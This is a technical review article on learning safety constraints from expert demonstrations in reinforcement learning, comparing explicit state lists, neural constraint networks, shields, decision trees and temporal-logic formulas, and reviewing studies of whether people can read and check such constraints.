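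On the strip of 20 cells, the lower edge of the forbidden stretch lies somewhere between cells 3 and 8. The learner could ask the expert for a demonstration that starts in cell 5. If the expert provides one, cells 4 and 5 are safe. If the expert refuses because cell 5 is forbidden, cells 5 to 7 are forbidden. Each answer roughly halves the range in which the edge can lie. With 12 limits, ten such answers for each would locate each one to within a thousandth of its original range, provided the learner can treat the expert's refusals as evidence.

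The halving works only because one answer settles many cells. If the forbidden set could have any shape, an answer about cell 5 would settle only cell 5. The learner could choose its questions to avoid asking about the same cell twice, but it would still need 64 million answers to cover 64 million cells.

Yue and colleagues study how to choose observations without assuming any shape. They compare two ways for a learner to explore the environment. The first rewards the learner for visiting state-action pairs it is still uncertain about. The second explores only with policies that earn a high reward and stay close to the cost budget, since these might be the best, and so ignores parts of the environment that no good policy would use. The limit on the number of samples is proportional to $|S||A|$ for both, but the second can have a smaller constant.

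They tested both on four small grid worlds in which 5% of moves were random, against four common exploration strategies. The restricted strategy needed the fewest samples. On two of the grids, however, the learned set never fully matched the true one. The learner looks only for the constraints it needs to explain the expert's best route, and the missing cells made no difference to that route. More efficient exploration reaches this incomplete set sooner but doesn't add the missing cells.

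### A network that scores any pair

A neural network can learn constraints without a list of candidates or a known shape. In the method of Anwar and colleagues, the network scores state-action pairs, and training raises the scores of pairs the expert used and lowers the scores of pairs the current agent uses. The agent then learns to avoid pairs with low scores, and the two steps repeat. An extra term in the objective favours scores near 1, which mean "allowed", to keep the network from forbidding more pairs than necessary.

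They tested the network on two simulated robots, a two-legged runner with 18 state dimensions and a four-legged walker with 113. Dividing each of the walker's dimensions into 20 intervals would give about $10^{147}$ cells. With the network, the agents received about as much reward as the expert on both robots, with hardly any constraint violations.

The constraint was much simpler than the robots. Both had to avoid horizontal positions below −3, so the constraint depended on only one dimension of the state. The experiment shows that a network can pick out the relevant dimension from more than a hundred, but not that it can learn a complicated forbidden region that depends on all of them. Baiyu Peng and Aude Billard make a similar criticism in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning*, reporting that earlier neural methods did relatively poorly on constraints with curved boundaries.

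A second test by Anwar and colleagues shows how hard it is to notice when such a network forbids too much. They transferred the walker's constraint to a simple point-shaped robot and to a walker with two disabled legs. Since a point has no legs, they had to retrain the network for the point robot using only the walker's two position coordinates. Agents with the resulting constraint performed as well as the expert. Agents with constraints from two simpler networks never broke the true constraint but earned less than an agent that ignored it. Anwar and colleagues had to infer from these low rewards that the simpler networks had forbidden too many pairs, because there was no list of entries to compare with the true constraint. On the original walker, one of these networks had done as well as theirs.

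Peng and Billard also identify a problem in the training. The agent and the expert often pass through the same safe states, so the training pushes the scores of those states up and down at the same time. The network may then classify a state as forbidden even though the expert visited it.

Their remedy is to treat demonstrated states as safe but leave the states on higher-reward trajectories without a label at first, since only some of them need be forbidden. The learner then proceeds as follows:

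1. For each unlabelled state, calculate the average distance to the nearest few demonstrated states.
2. Label the state forbidden if that distance exceeds a threshold.
3. Train a network to separate the states labelled forbidden from the demonstrated ones.
4. Train the agent under the new constraint, collect its high-reward trajectories and start again.

Suppose a robot has to move its hand across a table without passing over a cup. The learner examines a faster route than the demonstrated ones and labels a point on it forbidden if the point is more than five centimetres from every demonstrated position. A point above the cup is 12 centimetres from the nearest demonstrated position, so the learner labels it forbidden. Another point on the same route is two centimetres from the nearest demonstrated position, so it stays unlabelled.

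The threshold is a guess about the size of the forbidden region. At zero, the learner forbids nearly every state that the expert did not visit, which is the same useless optimum that the likelihood method has. If the threshold is too high, the learner never labels a small obstacle. A fixed distance also leaves a strip along an obstacle's edge unlabelled when demonstrators pass close to it. Peng and Billard therefore also label the state on each high-reward trajectory that is closest to the states already labelled.

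Distance in centimetres makes sense for hand positions, but it is harder to define distance between states that differ in angle, speed and force. Peng and Billard rescale all dimensions to the same spread and label a chosen percentage of the most distant states, but they admit that the choice is tricky. They report more accurate constraints and safer agents than with earlier methods in four test environments, including one where a robot had to keep away from cups.

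SafeQIL (Papadopoulos and Vouros, February 2026) judges a state by how likely the experts were to visit it. It produces a safe policy but no separate constraint. A person can query the estimated likelihood for any state, but a low value means only that the experts seldom went there, which may be because the state is forbidden or because it leads nowhere useful.

Other current work still aims for a constraint separate from the policy. Zhang and colleagues (October 2026) train their constraint function without examples of unsafe behaviour and illustrate it with a flying robot and a swimming robot that must avoid collisions on the way to a goal.

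### Testing a state and reading the set

A network is as useful as a list to an agent choosing its next action. But people who want to check the constraint before using it want to know what the set contains, including states they haven't thought of, and a network doesn't store a list of its contents.

People can query the network at many random states, but this works badly in high dimensions. If the network wrongly forbids a region that spans a tenth of each dimension's range, the queries will probably miss it.

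| Dimensions | Share of the space in the pocket | Random queries | Chance of missing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 1,000 | less than 1 in 20,000 |
| 7 | 0.00001% | 1,000,000 | 90% |

If the pocket covers a tenth of the range in each dimension, a thousand queries will almost certainly find it on a flat map, but a million will probably miss it for an arm with seven joints. Queries can also miss a dangerous pocket that the network wrongly allows.

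When the constraint depends on two or three dimensions, a picture can show the whole set. Yue and colleagues draw the forbidden points they infer in a maze as dots on its plan, Peng and Billard show a red region around the cups, and Zhang and colleagues mark the unsafe set in red along the robots' paths. Viewers can see at once if an obstacle is missing or too large. A single picture can't show everything in six dimensions. Chou and colleagues show their six-dimensional limits in separate plots of position and angle. This loses nothing because the limits form a box, so each one holds whatever the other values are. If the hand could tilt further when close to the table, separate plots would hide how the tilt limit depends on position.

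Methods that can only test single states also differ in how far their answers can be trusted. A trained network represents one of the many constraints that fit the data, and it returns a score even for states far from its training data. Chou and colleagues' program considers every box that fits the data and can return "unsure". It can also extend an answer from a point to a region. Around a state proved safe or unsafe, it finds the largest cube in which the same answer is proved for every other state. A route planner can use these regions directly, and a person can combine them into a partial map of the forbidden set.

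A set can also be too long to read, even when every entry is stored explicitly. If the greedy search could run on the seven-joint arm, it might return hundreds of millions of forbidden cells. At one entry per second, reading 300 million would take nine and a half years, and an error would be easy to overlook. A person can check the 12 limits on the hand's pose in a minute, even though they describe a continuous region with infinitely many states.

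## What does the list tell a reader, and when do rules tell more?

People read a learned constraint to understand what the expert was avoiding and to check the constraint before an agent relies on it. Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023) say in *Learning Logic Constraints from Demonstration* that sets of states or state-action pairs are explainable, unlike neural networks. How much a reader learns from a set depends on what they want to know.

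### What one entry explains

On the nine-cell map, the entry B1 explains why the expert took four moves when two would have been enough. It also lets a reader predict that an agent with this list will avoid B1 in any other task.

The likelihood method adds to the entry the percentage of expected trajectories that would pass through B1 without that entry, which is 92.5%. A person checking the list can use these percentages to decide which entries to question first.

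Each number depends on the entries picked before it, so a reader has to see the numbers in the order in which the learner picked the entries. None of the numbers is the probability that the cell is forbidden.

An entry that the learner has proved comes with different evidence, a route that scores better than the expert's and on which every other cell is known to be safe. A reader can trace that route on the map and reject the entry if the expert had some other reason not to take it, such as a meeting on the way.

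### What the entries leave out

The entry B1 doesn't show whether the cell contains a pit, a lion or a private garden, so a reader can't tell when the entry should be removed. B1 should come off the list when a lion leaves, but a pit will still be there next year. Similarly, a list of the cells to avoid on the icy road doesn't show that cell 4 is the deadly one and cell 3 only leads into it.

A list also doesn't show what its entries have in common. If twelve cells are forbidden because they are muddy, the reader sees only twelve cell names, unless the designer has supplied mud as a feature.

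A missing entry can mean either that something is allowed or that the learner missed a ban. Someone who reads the list from Scobee and Sastry's grid experiment would assume that agents may move diagonally up and to the left, although the ban on that move is the one the learner missed. The list would be less misleading if it also named the moves and cells about which the demonstrations provide no evidence.

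Rules about order cause a more serious problem. Suppose visitors to the nine cells must collect a pass in A3 before they enter B2. Every demonstrator fetches the pass and then walks through B2. A learner that discards any candidate constraint broken by a demonstrator will therefore leave B2 off its list of forbidden cells. The agent then walks into B2 without a pass, and a reader can't tell from the list that a pass was ever required.

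The designer can fix this by adding "has the pass" to the state, but only if they know in advance that the pass matters. Liu and colleagues describe a more general alternative, in which the constraint applies to a whole trajectory and need not be a sum of single-step costs.

### Shields are long lists with few errors

Shields are a useful test of whether people can read a long list. A shield is usually a table of the allowed actions for every state. Engineers compute it from a model of the environment and a written specification, not from demonstrations. Its entries are therefore correct if the model and the specification are, and any difficulty in reading them does not come from mistakes in learning.

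*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a hot water tank with an inflow valve. The specification, a formula with four parts, requires the water level to stay above 0 litres and below 100 litres, and the valve to stay closed for at least three seconds after it closes and open for at least three seconds after it opens. In the model of the tank, up to 1 litre per second flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open.

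From these few lines, the method builds a game with 602 states and works out which actions are safe in each. One result is that the valve may not open when the level is above 93 litres. The table leaves "open" out of the safe actions at 94 litres without explaining why, but a reader can work out the reason from the specification. Once open, the valve has to stay open for three seconds, in which up to six litres can flow in, and that could bring the level to 100.

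The three-second rules depend on order, but the shield can enforce them because its states include the valve's recent history. At each water level, the states must record whether the valve is open or closed and whether it has been that way for one second, two seconds or longer. That makes six cases per level for a rule that can be stated in one sentence.

*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) calls a shield "a sort of black box" from the user's point of view, because it doesn't explain why an action may be unsafe. The paper suggests converting shields into decision trees, although the trees might block more actions than necessary.

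### From a table to a hierarchy of trees

A decision tree is a series of questions about a state, such as "is the obstacle less than five metres away?", with an answer at the end of each path. In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) replace a shield's table with trees at three levels.

They first calculate the risk of every action in every state. This is the probability that the agent will violate the specification within a given number of steps if it takes the action and then behaves as safely as possible. The user sets the highest acceptable risk, and the method sorts the states into four classes. With an acceptable risk of zero, the icy road has at least one cell in each class.

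| Class | Definition | Icy road |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | every action has an acceptable risk | cells 1 and 5 |
| Critical | some actions have an acceptable risk, others do not | cell 2 |
| Dangerous | no action has an acceptable risk, but nothing has gone wrong yet | cell 3 |
| Unsafe | the violation has happened | cell 4 |

Unlike the plain list of cells to avoid, these classes separate the ice from the failure it leads to. They depend on a specification of the failure, which safe demonstrations cannot supply.

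The first tree assigns any state to one of the four classes. Its questions can use the state's own measurements or quantities that the user defines, such as the distance to the nearest vehicle. The second level has a separate tree for each group of critical or dangerous states, which shows the actions the shield allows in those states. If the user asks why an action is blocked, the method builds a third tree of what could happen after that action.

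Rieder and colleagues illustrate the three levels with a car at position 3 and an obstacle at position 7. The first tree classifies the state as critical because the obstacle is between 3 and 10 metres away. The second allows only braking because the obstacle is less than 5 metres away. The third shows that one more step at the same speed would put the car at position 5, where it would hit the obstacle within two steps even if it braked.

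When outcomes are random, the third tree collects the most probable bad outcomes until their total probability exceeds the acceptable risk. In one test, an agent crosses a frozen lake with holes and slips on 5% of its moves. At one position, the shield blocks a move north. The tree shows a set of paths into holes with a total probability of 0.08, just above the limit of 0.075.

The remaining tests used a simulated highway and an aircraft that must stay near the centre line while taxiing. The table gives the number of entries in each shield and the number of nodes in each tree.

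| Benchmark | Shield table | Single tree | First-level tree | Second-level tree (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| Taxiing, first version | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |
| Taxiing, second version | 1,107 | 37 | 33 | 5 |

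For the largest shield, the appendix gives somewhat different sizes, just under 70 nodes for the first level and an average of 36 for the second. A low average can also include a large tree. On the two-lane highway with variable speed, one second-level tree has 81 nodes and the others are small.

Most of the reduction in size comes from replacing the table with a single tree. This shrinks the largest table by a factor of about 400, and the first level of the hierarchy is about ten times smaller than that tree. But in three of the six benchmarks, a first-level tree and an average second-level tree together have slightly more nodes than the single tree.

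Node counts also measure the effort of reading a whole tree, but a reader checking one decision follows only one path. If the trees for the largest shield were perfectly balanced, a path would take about eight questions in the single tree and about nine in the two smaller trees together. The hierarchy helps mainly because the reader can learn how serious the situation is from the first few questions and stop there.

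The trees classify every state exactly as the table does, so they block no additional actions. But they stay small only if somebody supplies good questions. Rieder and colleagues attribute the size of the trees for three lanes and variable speed to a few special cases, such as changing lanes and braking just in time. A measurement designed for those cases would shrink the trees drastically but require more detailed knowledge of driving. On the frozen lake, the trees grew when holes covered 20% of the map, because critical and dangerous states between neighbouring holes were harder to separate.

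A designer could convert a learned list into a tree in the same way, but an exact tree would reproduce every false entry. These errors would also make the tree longer, because a single wrongly forbidden cell in open ground requires up to four extra questions, one for each side.

Rieder and colleagues measure a tree's explainability by its number of nodes. They did not test the trees on people, but they name a user study as future work.

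### Reading a formula off the demonstrations

The learner can also skip the list and fit a tree to the demonstrations. The tree in *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* is called *one-class* because all its training examples are of one kind, namely safe behaviour. The learner builds it as follows:

1. Describe every demonstrated state-action pair by measurements such as position or speed, and draw a box around all of them.
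2. For each measurement, find the ranges in which the demonstrated values cluster.
3. Split the box along the measurement that separates the clusters best, and keep only the parts that contain demonstrations.
4. Repeat inside each part until the tree reaches a chosen depth.

The boxes at the ends of the branches make up the safe set, and everything outside them is forbidden. The learner writes the forbidden set as a list of rules, each made of comparisons joined by "and". A pair is forbidden if it matches any rule.

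This procedure needs neither the expert's reward nor a simulator. Without them, it cannot distinguish regions the experts avoided from regions they had no reason to visit, so the first formula forbids both. To remove the unnecessary rules, the learner trains an agent under the formula, records how often the agent breaks each rule during training, and deletes the rules it hardly ever breaks. A rule that the agent keeps breaking in pursuit of reward is more likely to be a real constraint, for the same reason that the greedy search prefers cells with many expected visits.

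In the paper's example, experts travel from the lower left of a square to the upper right by going along the bottom and then up the right side. The first formula has six rules. Pruning leaves only one, which forbids every point with $x$ between 0.1 and 0.7 and $y$ above 0.3.

The paper also wrongly claims that a union of boxes is always convex, and uses this to argue that a policy is safe if its average measurements lie in the safe set. In this example, the points (0.2, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.8) are both safe, but the point halfway between them is forbidden. The experiments don't depend on the claim, because they penalize the agent for every step that breaks the formula.

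### A dozen cells in one rule

Suppose robots work in a warehouse with columns A to H and rows 1 to 8. Shelves occupy columns D to F in rows 3 to 6. An explicit list has twelve entries:

D3, D4, D5, D6, E3, E4, E5, E6, F3, F4, F5, F6.

If the demonstrations cover all the open floor, a one-class tree can split the floor into three groups of columns. In columns A to C and G to H, the robots use every row. In columns D to F, they use only rows 1, 2, 7 and 8. The unused rows there give a single rule, "column D to F and row 3 to 6". It forbids the same twelve cells, and a reader can see at once that they form one block.

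Now suppose that no recorded robot used the aisle behind the shelves, in rows 7 and 8 of columns D to F. The demonstrations no longer show where the block ends, and the rule becomes "column D to F and row 3 or higher". It covers 18 cells, six of which are open floor. An agent going from C7 to G7 then needs 14 moves around the bottom of the shelves instead of four through the aisle.

Pruning doesn't correct this. Many short routes run through the shelves, so the agent often breaks the rule, and the learner keeps the whole rule, including the six open cells. A learner that scored each cell separately would expect little traffic in the back aisle and would probably leave those cells off its list. The rule is shorter because it pools the evidence for many cells, which also means the learner forbids cells with weak evidence when the evidence for the others is strong.

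The mistake is easier to spot in the rule, though. Anyone who knows the shelves end at row 6 will question "row 3 or higher", whereas six extra names on a list of 18 look like all the others.

Rules lose this advantage when the forbidden cells have nothing in common. Twelve separate pits would need twelve rules with up to four limits each, or up to 48 numbers in total, and a list of twelve cell names is easier to read.

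### Rules that forbid too much

Demonstrators who break the constraint can also distort a rule. Baert, Leroux and Simoens tested this on a simple map where agents cross from the lower left to the upper right and part of the ground is closed. They used a different learner with two networks. The first learns what the experts' states look like, then checks unconstrained routes and marks the states that do not fit. The second separates the marked states from the others. Its layers correspond to comparisons, "and", and "or", so a person can read it as a rule.

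The overlap in the table is the area that both the true and the learned region cover, divided by the area that at least one of them covers.

| Demonstrators who ignored the constraint | Learned rule | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $x < 10.9$ and $y > 7.6$ | 0.86 |
| 10% | $x < 11$ and $y > 6.2$ | 0.81 |
| 20% | $x < 10$ and $y > 4.4$ | 0.67 |
| 30% | $x < 10$ and $y > 13.8$ | 0.40 |

With 20% violators, the rule reaches about three units further down than the one learned from clean data, so it forbids too much. With 30%, it permits most of the forbidden area. Baert and colleagues conclude that the method copes with up to 20% violators. That is generous, since a third of the combined area is already wrong at that level. The rule "$y > 4.4$" looks as trustworthy as "$y > 7.6$", so a reader also needs the map to notice the difference.

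The depth of a one-class tree has a similar effect. A deeper tree fits tighter boxes around the demonstrations, so its formula forbids more. The agent then breaks the true constraint less often, but may also get less reward because it can hardly depart from what the experts did. Demonstrations of a difficult task can also make the rules too strict. A simulated robot that only had to reach a goal got an average reward of 13.9 with rules learned from that task, but 0.5 with rules learned from robots that had to push a box.

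### What the formula for a motorway contains

The one-class tree's most realistic test used recordings of vehicles on German motorways. The measurements were the vehicle's speed in two directions, the distances to vehicles ahead and behind in three lanes, and the distances to the edges of the road. Agents trained on either 52 of the traffic scenarios or all 3,000. The researchers compared them with unconstrained agents and with agents whose hand-written reward penalised collisions and leaving the road.

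They report that the agents with learned rules left the road less often, had fewer collisions and earned more reward than both alternatives. They present the results as training curves averaged over ten runs instead of final rates. Nobody knows the true constraint in this setting, so the test measures only two kinds of accident and doesn't show whether the rules are right.

A reader can check the formula for errors. After pruning, it has 15 rules, eight of which are a single comparison. One forbids speeds below 20.67 and another forbids speeds above 47.47. If these are metres per second, the permitted range is about 74 to 171 km/h. An agent would break the lower limit in any traffic jam. That limit is probably there because the recorded traffic was moving freely, and a reader can correct it quickly.

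The seven longer rules are harder to understand. The last one combines nine comparisons and in effect forbids an agent to stay in the right-hand lane when the lane to its left is clear both ahead and behind. The researchers call it debatable whether this behaviour is desired, since the agent will prefer the left or middle lane. The rule is false, because German traffic law requires drivers to keep right. The error was found by reading the formula, which would have been much harder with a neural network. But the researchers themselves found it, and they wrote a paragraph to make the rule understandable.

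### Formulas that include order

None of these rules can express that one event must not happen before another. *ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) searches for formulas in *temporal logic*, which adds words such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary comparisons. An example is "Stay away from blue until you reach green".

The number of possible formulas is enormous, so the method uses a *genetic algorithm*, which improves a population of candidates by recombining the best ones:

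1. Start with short formulas made from one or two comparisons and one temporal word. A state with ten measurements allows 860 of these, from which the method draws a sample, and it adds some longer random ones.
2. Adjust the thresholds in each formula, and score it by the share of earlier agents' runs that violate it. A formula that any demonstration violates scores zero, and long formulas lose points.
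3. Make new formulas from the best ones by swapping parts between two of them, by replacing or deleting a part, or by inserting another logical word. Score the results and repeat.
4. Train an agent to earn as much reward as possible under the best formula, add its runs to the collection, and search again.

The score follows the same principle as the greedy search. The method lets the agent obey a rule about order by adding the rule's current stage, such as whether the agent has reached green yet, to the state. The stage follows from the learned formula, whereas the designer of the pass example had to add it by hand.

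Cho and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks with known constraints. For each task, they took one learned formula as an example, generated 1,000 runs that satisfied it, and counted how many broke the true constraint.

| Task | True constraint | Runs that broke it |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | always avoid red, and avoid blue until reaching green | 1.3% |
| Navigation | visit red, green and blue in that order | 18.5% |
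| Wiping a surface | press on it between two points and not elsewhere | 0% |
| Inserting a peg | keep the peg in contact with the hole and the gripper while turning it | 11.2% |

Agents trained under the learned formulas did worse, because the training penalises violations instead of excluding them. In the first navigation task, their violation rate reached 32.5%. In new environments with more steeply tilted holes, agents broke the peg constraint in 63.3% of runs, though most violations were slight. Five comparison methods without temporal logic had violation rates above 85.9% in new environments, except for one agent that often got stuck at the start of the wiping task.

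The formula for the first navigation task also shows how hard such formulas are to read. In words, it is "(always avoid red, and avoid blue) until reaching green". In temporal logic, "always" covers the rest of the run, so an agent that starts outside green must avoid red to the end, though many readers would conclude that red is allowed once the agent has reached green. The learned formula looks different from the true one but means almost exactly the same thing.

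### What happens when people read constraints

Siu, Leahy and Mann (*STL*, 2023) tested whether people can check constraints written in temporal logic. They first searched the literature from 2012 to 2022 and found 25 papers that called such formulas interpretable. None had tested that claim on anyone other than its authors.

For their own experiment, they recruited 62 adults, including researchers who work with formal logic. Each participant saw 30 situations from a game of capture the flag on a grid, together with a constraint on the blue team's movements, shown as a formula, indented English text or a decision tree. Participants had to say whether every plan that obeyed the constraint would win the game for blue, some of those plans would lose, or no plan could obey it. They practised beforehand and received extra money for correct answers.

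On average, participants answered 45% of the questions correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the constraints in the experiment were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%.

Participants tended to approve constraints, so they did well on valid ones but usually failed to notice when a constraint permitted a losing plan. In a safety check, approving a bad constraint is worse than rejecting a valid one, because it corresponds to missing a dangerous state that the constraint leaves out. Participants were also almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, so asking them how sure they were would not have revealed the errors.

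People who knew more about formal logic scored higher, but the relationship was weak. Neither the format nor the complexity of the constraint made a significant difference. This casts doubt on node counts as a measure of explainability and on the assumption that a tree is easier to check than the formula it represents. However, a study of 62 people could have missed a smaller effect, and the formulas had only 17 to 49 symbols.

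The task was demanding because participants had to consider every plan the constraint allowed and check both that blue stayed safe and that it reached the flag. People do much better on narrower questions. In *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026), people who read short rules for loans and fraud detection answered 92–100% of questions correctly when asked how one stated condition affected a prediction. Siu and colleagues cite a similar contrast among students of a formal specification language, who recognised symbols correctly 89% of the time but interpreted incomplete operations correctly only 63% of the time.

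The same gap probably exists for lists. Anyone can look up whether B1 is forbidden, but with 300 entries it is much harder to tell whether the agent still has a safe route across the map, unless somebody draws the list as a map.

Evidence on the best format is mixed. *RuleMatrix* (2018), a paper on displaying rules visually, cites a comprehensive study in which decision tables were the most effective format, but notes that other studies had different results. Preferences also vary with background. In *How Simple Can It Get?*, finance and risk professionals most often chose a rule that gives only the direction of each effect (57% of their assessments), while AI researchers mostly chose rules that add up points (72%).

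A larger experiment, *xSRL* (2024), had 270 participants evaluate explanations of agents with an added safety mechanism. The participants learned the safety constraints in plain language before seeing any explanations, so the experiment could not measure whether an explanation reveals a constraint that is new to the reader.

None of these experiments gave people a list of forbidden states, so Baert and colleagues' claim that such lists are explainable remains untested. Researchers could test it by planting an error in both the list of twelve shelf cells and the rule, giving each to a different group, and counting how many people in each group find the error.
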